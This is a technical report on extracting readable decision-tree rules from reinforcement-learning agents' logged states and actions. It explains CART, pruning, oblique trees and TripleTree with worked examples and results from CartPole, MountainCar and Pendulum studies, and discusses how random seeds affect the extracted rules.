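# Extracting Decision-Tree Rules from a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Logs, and How Random Seeds Affect Them

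## What does it mean to explain an agent from its logs alone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Many agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can read a large one as a set of rules. Researchers have therefore recorded the situations a trained agent meets and the action it takes in each, then fitted a small decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a speed exceeds some threshold, and each path from the top of the tree to a final answer reads as an if-then rule. Fitting the tree requires only the record, so it can be done even when no simulator exists or when running the agent would be costly or unsafe.

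### CartPole and the basic terms

CartPole is a common test problem in reinforcement learning and a convenient example for learning the field's vocabulary. A simulated cart moves along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for a library of such test problems, gives the full specification. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, which here consists of four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical and the pole's angular velocity ω. The agent responds with an *action*, which in CartPole is either a push to the left or a push to the right. The environment (everything outside the agent, here the simulated physics) then produces the next state and a *reward*, which is +1 for every step.

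An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. It begins with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version). The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode, which in CartPole equals the number of steps it lasted. *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, presents the record-and-fit method in a very plain form. The study's threshold for solving the task is an average return of 475 over 100 episodes, or 195 in the older version.

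A *policy* is the mapping from states to actions that an agent follows. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, written π(s) = a, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to every action in each state, written π(a|s). The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* shows a typical CartPole starting state, roughly (0.012, −0.010, 0.023, 0.015). If the agent pushes right in that state, the four numbers and the word "right" make one row of a *state-action log*. Each episode adds at most 500 rows. A tree-fitting algorithm can treat the log like any other table in which some columns are used to predict another.

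### What a surrogate explains

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network behind its trained CartPole agent, though small by current standards, has 9,155 adjustable weights. The network combines the four inputs through layers of nonlinear functions, so no single weight represents a rule like "push right when the pole leans right". The paper's agent for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, has 134,656 weights. MountainCar has only two state variables, so the agent's policy can be drawn as a coloured map. The map was needlessly complicated, with patches of odd actions in regions that the agent never entered during its own episodes. Much of what a network encodes may therefore not affect how the agent behaves in practice.

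Saulières defines a surrogate model as an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy, used to understand the agent's behaviour. It explains the agent without examining the inside of its network. The explanation is *post-hoc*, meaning it is produced after training, whereas an *intrinsic* explanation comes from a policy designed to be readable. Decision trees are the most common form of surrogate, used in 17 of the 34 surrogate-policy works in Saulières's survey.

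In CartPole, explaining an agent from its logs produced two rules that anyone who has balanced a broom on a palm can judge. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded a trained agent and fitted a tree with three levels of tests using CART, an algorithm that grows a tree one threshold at a time. They then simplified the tree by hand. If the pole is turning slowly (|ω| below 0.08), the first rule is to push towards the side on which it leans. If it is turning faster, the second rule is to push in the direction that slows the turning.

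A small surrogate is not always a readable one, however. In their 2023 paper Engelhardt and colleagues also found an oblique tree for CartPole, meaning a tree whose tests compare a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold. It consists of a single test:

4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.1497θ + 1.5203ω ≤ −0.0003

The rule has seven parameters instead of 9,155: four weights, one threshold and two possible actions. But its test adds a distance, an angle and two kinds of speed, so the sum has no direct physical meaning. The paper acknowledges that such rules are hard for people to interpret.

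The surrogate describes the agent's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it, which is why Engelhardt and colleagues call their approach "phenomenological". Two networks with quite different internals would produce the same log, and therefore the same tree, if they chose the same action in every logged state. Ignoring the mechanism also makes the method widely usable, since the log can come from an agent trained with any algorithm, from hand-written rules or from a person.

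### Log-only, query and simulator access

How much an investigator can find out depends on what is still available once training has ended.

With *log-only access*, the investigator has the state-action log but cannot query the agent again. The investigator can still fit a tree to some of the recorded episodes and use the others to measure its fidelity, the share of states in which the tree chooses the same action as the agent. But the investigator cannot determine from the log what the agent would have done in a state it never encountered. The investigator also cannot run the tree in the environment to measure its return, and can only estimate that return indirectly.

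With *query access*, the investigator also has the trained network and can feed it any state, but has no simulator of the system it controls. This makes it possible to fill gaps in the log. One sampling method from Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) takes the lowest and highest value of each state variable in the agent's episodes and widens that range at both ends by 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). It then draws states uniformly from the resulting box and records the agent's action in each. Some of these states may be physically impossible. In Pendulum, another standard task, the state contains both the cosine and the sine of one angle, and two numbers picked independently will almost never be the cosine and sine of the same angle. The researchers had to draw the angle first and compute both values from it. For a less familiar system, an investigator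 may not know which combinations to rule out.

*Simulator access* means that both the agent and the tree can run in the environment and produce new episodes. The 2023 paper uses this access to improve its trees over ten rounds. It fits trees to 20,000 samples from the agent's episodes, runs them and keeps the one with the highest return. It then picks 1,000 of the states that this tree visited, labels them with the agent's actions, adds them to the data and fits again. The data then includes the agent's actions in states that the tree reached through its own mistakes. A simulator also allows the most direct test of a tree, which is to run it for many episodes and compare its average return with the agent's.

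This report uses *environment-free extraction* to mean deriving rules from an existing log without running the environment or a simulator of it. The term applies only to the fitting step. Engelhardt and colleagues trained their agents in simulated environments, ran them there to record the log, fitted trees to the log without using the simulator, and then ran each tree in the simulator for 100 episodes to score it. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022) describes the same steps up to the fitting, but with a different rule learner: training an agent in a five-by-five grid world, logging its state-action pairs in test environments, and fitting rules to predict its actions.

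An explanation can also depend on a simulator in less obvious ways. Engelhardt and colleagues grew ten candidates for every oblique tree in the 2023 paper, including those fitted only to recorded episodes, and kept the one that earned the highest return when run. Such results are good evidence of what log-fitted trees can achieve, but someone with only the log could not have obtained the scores or used them to choose a tree, and would sometimes have ended up with a different one.

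### Where the log may be all there is

Medicine is the clearest example of a field where decisions must be explained from logs alone. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) notes that trying out policies on patients would be unethical and impractical, so only observational data remain. *Explaining by Imitating* (2023) adds that nobody knows the dynamics of a patient's illness in advance or can estimate them by repeated exploration, which rules out a trustworthy simulator. Its method for describing diagnostic decisions, applied to Alzheimer's disease, therefore had to learn "completely offline". *POETREE* (Pace and Chan, 2022) fits decision-tree policies to physicians' recorded actions under the same restriction. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that even evaluating a treatment policy has to rely on data already collected.

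The decision-makers in these three modelling studies are clinicians, not trained reinforcement-learning agents. The fitting problem has the same form, but a clinician may act on information that nobody recorded. An artificial agent is easier to explain in this respect if its network has no memory, because it then acts only on its current inputs, and a log can record all of them.

Building control is closer to the case in this report. Heating and cooling systems produce years of operating records, and *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) describes a line of work that trains agents directly on such records without producing an interactive environment. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) also considers training when historical data is abundant but collecting more is not allowed. Goldfeder (2025) observes in *Evaluating Performance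 of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* that operators may hesitate to deploy a controller whose decisions they cannot follow, so there is a practical demand for rules.

Cho and Park (2021), in *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control*, extracted rules from an agent trained to control summer cooling in an existing South Korean office building with two chillers, ice storage and 18 geothermal heat pumps. They fitted a decision tree at most four levels deep to state-action pairs from the last 50 of the agent's 500 training episodes. In a three-day comparison with the existing control, the resulting rules reduced energy use by 29.1% and the agent reduced it by 31.9%. Cho and Park had trained the agent on a model built from the building's data. An agent trained directly on historical records would not come with such a model, so it would have to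 be explained without one.

The telecoms example is an intermediate case. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ericsson and two Swedish universities, assumes that the agent's states, actions and rewards are stored in a database. Its industrial agents tilt base-station antennas up or down by one degree, or leave them alone, to improve signal coverage and quality. The network is simulated, with seven base stations and 10,000 users, but a single run used so many resources that the researchers measured the performance of their rules there for only a few configurations. For the others they had to rely on the stored data, much as an investigator without a simulator would.

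### Explaining an agent and improving on it

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed log, but it aims to produce a new policy that earns a high return, rather than to explain the agent that was recorded. Koirala and Fleming (2024) use trees for this purpose in *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*. Their return-weighted method minimises the sum of (aₙ − π(sₙ))² · R̃ₙᵖ over the log, where aₙ is the recorded action, π(sₙ) is the tree policy's action in the same state, and R̃ₙ is the discounted reward that followed, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the exponent p is zero, every row counts equally and the method reduces to imitation, which is what an explanation needs. As p grows, rows that led to poor outcomes lose weight, and the policy differs more from the agent's behaviour wherever the agent did badly. Their return-conditioned method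 takes the future reward and the time step as additional inputs, so a user can request a high return when the policy runs. On two classic control tasks, policies fitted to recordings of middling quality reached expert-level returns, so they would be wrong as descriptions of the recorded agent. They are also hard to read, because each is a sum of many trees. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor thesis at Delft, Polenciuc (2025) tried single trees instead and found that compact ones lost much of the performance, while trees large enough to compete were too big for a person to audit. The return-conditioned trees also reacted unpredictably when the requested return changed, even though every test in them could be inspected.

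### Random seeds

This procedure uses random numbers at several points, first to set the four starting values of every CartPole episode. Computers produce these numbers with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed algorithm whose output only looks random. A *random seed* is the number that initialises the generator, so running the same program with the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers.

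The *training seed* controls the randomness in the agent's training, such as its network's initial weights and its exploratory actions. The *logging seed* controls the recorded episodes, including their starting states and, if the policy is stochastic, the actions drawn from it. Terra and colleagues used seed 0 for the first episode of their log and raised it by one for each later episode. The *fitting seed* controls how the investigator splits the log into parts for fitting and checking, and any random choices in the tree-growing algorithm. Each of these seeds may be more than one number in the code. In Gym, for example, the toolkit that supplied CartPole to many of these studies, a user who samples random actions must seed the set of actions separately from the environment to make the samples reproducible.

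All three seeds can affect the extracted rules, and published reports do not always distinguish them. Engelhardt and colleagues average their results over five repetitions "with different seeds". From that phrase alone, a reader cannot tell whether each repetition used a new agent, a new log or only a new tree.

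## How does CART turn a log into rules?

CART (Classification and Regression Trees) comes from a 1984 book of the same name by the statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors. In a state-action log, the state variables are the *features* and the agent's action is the *label*. CART splits the rows into groups until the action is the same, or nearly the same, throughout each group. Engelhardt and colleagues used the version in scikit-learn, a free Python library. Scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* explains the mathematics.

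### Choosing the first test

The log below has only nine records, all invented, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. They describe a pole-balancing agent that observes only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, in arbitrary units. Negative values mean the pole is leaning or turning left.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
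| ω | −10 | −6 | −8 | −2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Action | L | L | L | L | R | R | R | R | L |

In the first eight records, the agent pushes in the direction the pole leans. In the ninth, the pole leans right but is already turning left, and the agent pushes left.

A candidate test splits the records by whether one feature is at or below a threshold. All thresholds between two neighbouring recorded values give the same split, so CART needs only one per gap, normally the midpoint. The eight distinct angles give seven thresholds and the nine distinct velocities give eight, for a total of 15 candidates.

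To compare them, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one for discrete actions is the *Gini impurity*:

H = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group's records with action k. H is the probability that two records picked at random from the group, with replacement, have different actions. It is 0 for a group with a single action and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The whole log has five lefts and four rights, so its impurity is 1 − (5/9)² − (4/9)² = 40/81, or 0.494.

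The score of a candidate test is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes:

G = (n_left / n) · H_left + (n_right / n) · H_right

The test θ ≤ 0 puts four lefts on one side, with impurity 0. The other side has four rights and one left, with impurity 1 − (4/5)² − (1/5)² = 0.32. The weighted average is (4/9) × 0 + (5/9) × 0.32 = 0.178. The test ω ≤ 0.5 puts all five lefts on one side and all four rights on the other, so its weighted average is 0. The best candidates and some of their neighbours compare as follows.

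| Test | At or below the threshold | Above the threshold | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ ≤ −1.5 | 3 L | 2 L, 4 R | 0.296 |
| θ ≤ 0 | 4 L | 1 L, 4 R | 0.178 |
| θ ≤ 1.5 | 5 L, 1 R | 3 R | 0.185 |
| ω ≤ −3 | 4 L | 1 L, 4 R | 0.178 |
| ω ≤ 0.5 | 5 L | 4 R | 0 |
| ω ≤ 4 | 5 L, 1 R | 3 R | 0.185 |

CART therefore tests ω, and the resulting rule is: *if ω ≤ 0.5, push left; otherwise, push right.*

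The rule reproduces all nine actions, but the agent may not switch at exactly 0.5. That threshold is the midpoint of a gap in the log, and any value from −2 up to just below 3 would have separated the records equally well. The rule also omits the angle, although θ ≤ 0 alone predicts eight of the nine actions. When two features are correlated, CART keeps whichever separates the records slightly better, so a feature's absence from a tree is weak evidence that the agent ignores it. Without the ninth record, both tests would score 0, and scikit-learn would pick one of them at random.

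### Growing and stopping

CART next repeats the search inside each group, using only the records that reached it. In the example both groups are already pure, so growth ends after one test. A real log usually needs more. scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier* gives a formula for how much a test contributes to the whole tree, the *weighted impurity decrease*:

(n / N) · (H − G)

N is the number of rows in the log, and n is the number at the current node (a point where the tree tests or decides). H is the node's impurity, and G is the score of the test. At the top of the tree n equals N, so θ ≤ 0 would have given a decrease of 0.316, while ω ≤ 0.5 gives the full 0.494. Further down, the factor n/N makes the decrease smaller for tests that affect few rows.

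The search is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best test at each node and never checks whether a worse first test would have allowed a better tree. Suppose an agent pushes left when θ and ω have the same sign and right when the signs differ, and the log contains one record of each combination. The starting impurity is 0.5, and splitting either feature at zero leaves it at 0.5 on both sides. Neither split looks useful as a first test, yet two levels of tests would reproduce the agent exactly. Searching for the best possible tree is impractical in general because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

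Unless the user sets limits, scikit-learn keeps splitting until every leaf (an end point of the tree) contains a single action or has too few rows to divide. Because the resulting tree can be very large, users can cap the number of levels or leaves, or require a minimum number of rows before a split, a minimum number in each leaf, or a minimum decrease in impurity. The row minimums offer less protection with an agent's log than with most tables because consecutive time steps are nearly identical, so five rows in a leaf may all record one swing of the pole in one episode.

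CART labels each leaf with the most common action among its rows. That action's share of the rows is worth reporting beside the rule, because a "push right" rule could mean that the agent pushed right in 51% of the matching rows or in all of them.

### Pruning

The alternative to stopping early is to grow a large tree and cut it back. *Cost-complexity pruning* charges a price α for every leaf and looks for the subtree that minimises

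R_α(T) = R(T) + α · (number of leaves in T)

In scikit-learn, R(T) is the total impurity of the leaves, each weighted by its share of the rows. For each test in the tree, the algorithm calculates the price at which the branch below it stops being worth keeping:

α_eff = (R(node) − R(branch)) / (leaves in branch − 1)

R(node) is the cost if that node became a leaf, and R(branch) is the cost of the branch as it stands. The algorithm removes the branch with the lowest α_eff, recalculates, and stops when every remaining α_eff exceeds the chosen α.

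For example, if the ω column is deleted from the nine-record log, CART starts with θ ≤ 0, which leaves a mixed group of four rights and one left. The best test within that group is θ ≤ 1.5, which isolates the two records with θ = 1. One is a left and the other a right, and no test on θ can separate them. For this second test, R(node) is (5/9) × 0.32 = 0.178 and R(branch) is (2/9) × 0.5 = 0.111, so α_eff is 0.067. With α set to 0.1, pruning removes the second test but keeps the first, whose α_eff is then 0.316.

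Pruning the second test does not reduce fidelity here, since the tree reproduces eight of the nine actions with or without it. The test only moved the error into a smaller leaf with a tied vote, and scikit-learn breaks ties by picking whichever action comes first in its internal order. The traditional version of R(T) counts misclassified rows instead of impurity, and would give this test an α_eff of exactly 0. Scikit-learn does no pruning by default. Its pruning example chooses α by the tree's score on data that was not used to fit it.

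### Continuous actions

Some agents choose a number, such as a torque or a valve setting, instead of one of a few options. CART then predicts the mean action ā of the rows in a leaf, and replaces Gini impurity with the mean squared error around it:

H = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. For example, four rows with torques −2, −1, 1 and 2 have a mean of 0 and a mean squared error of (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. A test that separates the negative torques from the positive ones leaves two groups with means −1.5 and 1.5, each with an error of 0.25, so the score falls from 2.5 to 0.25. If the action has several components, scikit-learn can store one mean per component in each leaf and average the improvement across components.

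Averaging can produce actions that the agent never takes. If half the rows in a leaf have torque −2 and half have +2, the leaf predicts 0, or no torque, in states where the agent always pushes hard. The squared error of such a leaf is 4, so printing the error beside each rule will reveal the problem.

Using a constant in each leaf is also wasteful when the agent's action changes smoothly with the state, because the tree needs a new leaf for every small change. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a linear formula in each leaf and judges each split by how well two such formulas fit the two sides. It then deletes features that hardly affect the fit and merges similar neighbouring leaves into one rule. The full method needs more than a log, because it queries the agent for its action in artificially perturbed states and gathers further data by running the surrogate.

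### Reading paths as rules

To turn a tree into rules, start at the top, follow one path to a leaf and join the tests along it with "and". If a path tests the same feature several times, only the tightest limits matter. The CartPole tree that Engelhardt and colleagues fitted to their trained agent, the one behind the two simplified rules described earlier, has seven leaves and therefore seven rules. With the thresholds rounded, they are:

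| Angular velocity ω | Angle θ (radians) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| up to −0.0795 | any | left |
| −0.0795 to −0.0012 | up to 0.0014 | left |
| −0.0795 to −0.0012 | above 0.0014 | right |
| −0.0012 to 0.0813 | up to −0.0018 | left |
| −0.0012 to 0.0813 | above −0.0018 | right |
| above 0.0813 | up to −0.0393 | left |
| above 0.0813 | above −0.0393 | right |

Exactly one rule applies to each state, so the rules cannot conflict and their order does not matter. They also cover states outside the recorded range. The last row, for example, applies to any angular velocity above 0.0813.

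Reducing the seven rules to two took some judgement. In the four middle rows, the angle thresholds are within about a tenth of a degree of vertical, so the researchers treated them as zero and merged the rows into "push towards the side on which the pole leans". They dropped the sixth row, in which the pole leans left but turns quickly to the right, because they assumed that this seldom happens. The two rules therefore give a different action from the fitted tree in that case, but they still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps in the simulator.

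A similar edit in MountainCar shows that simplifying a tree can make it a worse explanation of the agent. One leaf of the fitted tree had the action "no acceleration" for a car far to the left and moving slowly left. Changing that action to "accelerate left" made the tree much simpler and barely changed its return. The edited tree is a better controller, but it describes the agent slightly less accurately, because "no acceleration" was the agent's most common action in the logged states that reached that leaf.

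CART only builds the tree. A similar algorithm, C4.5, also converts the tree into rules and drops any condition whose removal makes a rule more accurate. An investigator can apply the same check to rules taken from a CART tree using only the log, though the shortened rules may then overlap and need to be applied in a set order.

### Depth, rare actions and the choice of features

A tree with d levels of tests can have up to 2^d leaves, or eight rules at three levels and 1,024 at ten. scikit-learn's documentation recommends starting with three levels to see how the tree fits, and warns that each further level doubles the number of rows needed to fill the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of leaves instead. A tree with K leaves always has K − 1 tests, and a leaf limit lets CART put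 more of them where the agent's behaviour is intricate. But one path may become long, so a single rule can have many conditions even when the tree is small. Without a simulator, the investigator has to choose the tree's size by testing it on episodes kept out of the fitting.

Many agents take one action most of the time. Imagine a log of 1,000 rows in which a controller leaves a valve alone 950 times and opens it 50 times. A tree with no tests at all, whose only rule is "leave it alone", has a fidelity of 95% and explains nothing about when the valve opens. scikit-learn advises balancing the classes before fitting, and its "balanced" setting gives each row the weight

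N / (number of actions × rows with that action)

In this log, a common row would weigh 0.53 and a rare one 10, so the two actions would have equal influence on where CART splits. But the weights also affect how each leaf is labeled. In a leaf with 90 "leave alone" rows and 10 "open" rows, the weighted totals are about 47 and 100, so the rule becomes "open the valve" for states where the agent left it alone nine times out of ten. For an explanation, it is safer to use the weights when growing the tree, label the leaves from the unweighted counts, and report fidelity separately for each action.

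How the log expresses each feature determines which rules are short. Engelhardt and colleagues tested their method on a hand-written MountainCar policy with a special case for v = 0, the first step of each episode. CART cannot test for equality, so the fitted tree enclosed zero between two thresholds, −0.000003 and 0.000006. Similarly, a condition on |ω| takes two tests on ω but only one if the log has a column for |ω|. In Pendulum, the log contains the cosine of the angle, so a single test, cos θ > 0.97, picks out every position within about 14 degrees of upright. The same rule would take two tests on the angle itself. The log also contains the sine, which a rule needs to tell left from right.

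An investigator can compute such columns from the log without querying the agent or a simulator. The previous action may also be useful if the log preserves row order. But each extra column makes CART more likely to find a split that works by coincidence, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, trees overfit easily with many features and few rows.

### Diagonal boundaries and oblique trees

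Each CART test uses one feature, so the tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes and every leaf is a rectangular box in the space of states. An agent's own boundaries are often diagonal. For example, a sensible pole-balancing agent might push right whenever θ + ω > 0, where θ is the pole's lean and ω is its turning speed. A CART tree can only approximate that diagonal line with a staircase of axis-parallel steps.

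Suppose the states are evenly spread over a square whose diagonal separates "left" from "right". If a tree cuts the square into k vertical strips of equal width, then cuts each strip once horizontally at the best height, it misclassifies 1/(4k) of the states. Getting the error down to 1% takes 25 strips and therefore 50 leaves. That gives the reader 50 rules with precise-looking thresholds, none of which shows that the agent adds two numbers and checks the sign.

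An oblique tree can draw the line with one test. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, write such a test as

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_{d+1} > 0

An oblique test with only one nonzero feature weight is an ordinary CART test. Good weights are hard to find because there can be far too many oblique splits to try. For n rows and d features, there are at most n · d distinct single-feature splits, so CART can try them all, but there may be as many as 2^d · C(n, d) oblique ones, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d rows from n. One full CartPole episode of 500 rows and four features has at most 2,000 single-feature splits and up to about 41 billion oblique splits. Murthy and colleagues' program, OC1, therefore starts from the best single-feature split and adjusts the weights one at a time while the impurity falls. It uses random jumps and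 restarts to escape local minima, but it may still miss the best split.

Kohler and colleagues got some oblique tests from ordinary CART by adding a column for the difference between each pair of features. A threshold on one of these columns acts as a diagonal cut. Their agents played Atari games using the coordinates of the objects on screen, where a difference is often a distance or a speed and so is easy to read. Trees without these columns scored well below the agents, even with many tests. The columns can be computed from a log alone, although the study's full procedure also ran its trees in the games. The method suits features in the same units. In CartPole, it would subtract an angle from a position, and fixed weights of 1 and −1 could not balance the two sensibly.

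Researchers disagree about how readable general oblique tests are. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes them as easy to inspect as long as the tree is shallow. Engelhardt and colleagues find them hard to interpret and suggest using the size of the weights as a guide. In another of their one-test CartPole rules, 2.788x − 1.843v + 41.16θ + 1.870ω < −0.0080, the angle has by far the largest weight, but a weight also depends on its feature's units. During an episode, the angle stays below 0.21 radians and can contribute at most about 8.6 to the sum, while the cart's position can reach 2.4 and contribute 6.7. Multiplying each weight by its feature's range in the log gives a fairer comparison.

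An oblique tree is therefore worth trying when a CART tree keeps alternating between the same two features with slowly shifting thresholds, which is how a staircase looks in a list of rules. However, Engelhardt and colleagues found that oblique trees did no better than CART trees of the same depth on most of their test problems, and sometimes did worse.

### TripleTree: grouping states by more than the action

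A CART tree fitted to actions doesn't show whether a situation is going well or what usually happens next. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) extends CART to include both. It groups states in which the agent's action, its expected future reward, and the way the state changes are all similar.

A plain state-action log is not enough for this. TripleTree also needs the reward at each step, the order of the rows, and markers for the start and end of each episode. From these it computes two further columns:

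- the *value*, Vₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …, which adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode and counts later ones less if the discount factor γ is below 1;
- the *state change*, Dₜ = Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ, which is the next state minus the current one.

The nine-record log could not supply either column because it has no rewards or time order. If a log breaks off mid-episode, the values near the break omit the rewards that would have followed, which is harder to notice.

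TripleTree calculates the impurity decrease of each candidate test three times, once for actions (Q_A), once for values (Q_V) and once for state changes (Q_D). It divides each by the corresponding impurity of the whole log (I_A, I_V, I_D), which puts them on a common scale, and adds them with weights chosen by the user:

Q* = w_A · Q_A/I_A + w_V · Q_V/I_V + w_D · Q_D/I_D

The weights (1, 0, 0) give a tree fitted only to actions, as in ordinary CART. Each leaf stores a predicted action, value and state change, along with the probability that the agent will move from that leaf to each other leaf. TripleTree estimates these probabilities by counting each visit to a leaf once, however long the agent stays there.

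Bewley and Lawry first tried the method on a simulated vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end. The state consists of position and speed, and the agent can only accelerate slightly left or right. They fitted trees with up to 200 leaves to 10,000 records. With equal weights, the trees predicted actions almost as well as trees fitted to actions alone, but only with more leaves. Someone who wants the shortest rules for the agent's actions should therefore leave the other two weights at zero.

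The tree supports several kinds of explanation. A *factual* explanation lists the limits of the current leaf. For example, the vehicle accelerates right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change that would alter the action, here raising the speed to at least 0.045. An ordinary CART tree also supports both. TripleTree can explain predicted values in the same way and trace likely routes from one leaf to another.

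The benefit was clearer in a lunar-landing simulation with eight state variables. Bewley and Lawry grew a tree from 100,000 observations of a trained agent and used separate validation data to settle on 450 leaves. That is too many rules to read, so they plotted the leaves' predictions against two variables at a time. The plots showed that the agent earned more reward when it approached from the left, and that it tended to overshoot when correcting a tilt in one direction but not the other, although the task is symmetric. A list of state-action rules might have hinted at the asymmetry, but without rewards and time order it could not have shown how much reward the agent lost as a result.

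## How well do trees fitted to recorded episodes reproduce an agent?

Fidelity measures how well a tree matches an agent's actions, and comparing returns measures how well it matches the agent's results. Researchers with a simulator have mostly compared returns. Small trees fitted to recorded episodes have matched agents on several simple control tasks, but on some harder tasks even large trees have failed.

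### The 2022 experiment

Engelhardt and colleagues published the record-and-fit method in 2022 and tested it on four control tasks. They tried several standard training algorithms, including DQN, PPO and TD3, and reported the most successful one for each task. DQN estimates the reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO directly adjusts the probability of each action. TD3 handles continuous actions, such as a torque.

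The researchers fitted each CART tree only to logged states that the agent had visited. They then ran the tree in the simulator for 100 episodes and compared its average return with the agent's. They repeated this with five seeds. The table gives the results for trees with three levels of tests, which have at most eight rules. The ± figures show how much the return varied between episodes.

| Task | Agent | Agent's return | Tree's return | Return that counts as solved |
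|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | −101.13 ± 10.45 | −105.29 ± 6.11 | −110 |
| Continuous MountainCar | TD3 | 91.40 ± 2.19 | 91.08 ± 2.16 | 90 |
| CartPole (200 steps) | PPO | 200.00 ± 0.00 | 200.00 ± 0.00 | 195 |
| Pendulum | TD3 | −154.17 ± 85.02 | −1241.24 ± 80.38 | no official value |

MountainCar deducts one point per step, so the tree took about four steps longer than the agent to reach the flag at the top of the hill. In the continuous version, the agent can choose any acceleration a between −1 and 1. It earns 100 points for reaching the flag and loses 0.1a² at each step. A tree with eight leaves can use only eight different accelerations, but it scored only 0.32 points less than the agent. The agent's accelerations fell mainly into two levels, which a few thresholds could separate. Even a tree with a single test, which pushed the car in the direction it was already moving,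 did fairly well.

The tree clearly failed on Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pole upright and hold it there. The penalty at each step is roughly the square of the pole's angle from vertical, plus smaller terms for speed and torque. Over 200 steps, the agent lost about 0.8 points per step and the tree lost 6.2. A pole that hung motionless would lose 9.9. The tree let the pole spin quickly through the upright position instead of stopping it there. Deeper trees did better only at sizes the researchers considered too large to explain anything.

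Engelhardt and colleagues also compared their trees with a more elaborate method from 2018, in which Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide a search through small readable programs. The published CartPole returns for two variants of that method were 143.2 and 183.2, both below the tree's 200. When Engelhardt and colleagues ran the published program, it scored 106.0, and when they ran it again for their 2023 follow-up, it scored 46.66. The trees did better by any of these figures, but how much better is uncertain.

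### Testing on rules known in advance

A high return does not prove that the extracted rules are the agent's rules, and a neural network has no list of true rules to compare them with. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore wrote policies by hand, logged them as if they were trained agents, and checked whether CART could recover the rules from the log.

On the first step, when the car is stationary, their MountainCar policy pushes right if the position is at or below −0.4887 and left otherwise. After that, it pushes in the direction of travel. The fitted tree has a different structure, because CART has to enclose zero velocity between two thresholds, but its rules are nearly the same and its position threshold is −0.4880. The tree's return was −107.46, against −106.42 for the original policy. Recovering the position threshold is the more impressive part, because the car is stationary only on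 the first step, so each episode gave only one row of data for that rule. The same policy also solves the continuous version of the task, where CART also recovered it almost exactly.

The handwritten CartPole policy is more complicated. CartPole has no "do nothing" action, so when the pole is nearly upright and nearly still, the policy imitates one by reversing its previous push. The researchers added the previous action to the log as a fifth input. The full policy is:

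- If the angle is within 0.08 radians of vertical and the angular velocity is below 0.4 in either direction, do the opposite of the previous action.
- If the angle is within 0.08 radians but the pole is turning faster, push in the direction that slows the turning.
- If the pole leans further than 0.08 radians, push towards the side on which it leans.

CART found all the right thresholds to within 0.0003 but arranged them differently, testing the previous action first. The tree balanced the pole for the full 200 steps, as the original did, and the researchers concluded that it represents the same decision process.

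The tree and the handwritten policy are not exactly equivalent, however. Suppose the pole leans right by 0.10 radians and turns left at 0.5, and the previous push was to the left. The handwritten policy pushes right because of the lean. The tree has no test for a strong rightward lean on that branch, so it pushes left because of the turning. A well-balanced pole probably rarely reaches such a state, so adding a test for it would improve CART's fit very little. The tree earns a perfect return despite this difference, which can be detected only because the true rules are available for comparison.

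These tests were also favourable to CART because the researchers wrote each policy as a small set of threshold conditions, which a small tree can express exactly or nearly so. The results show that CART can find simple rules when simple rules produced the log, but a neural network may not follow simple rules.

### A better CartPole rule

The seven rules in the previous section come from the tree fitted to the trained CartPole agent. The tree's first level tests whether the pole is turning left or right. This test alone gives a fairly good controller, which pushes in the direction the pole is turning. The second level separates slow turning from fast, at a speed of about 0.08 in either direction, but does not by itself change any action. The third level tests the pole's angle, which matters mainly when the pole is turning slowly.

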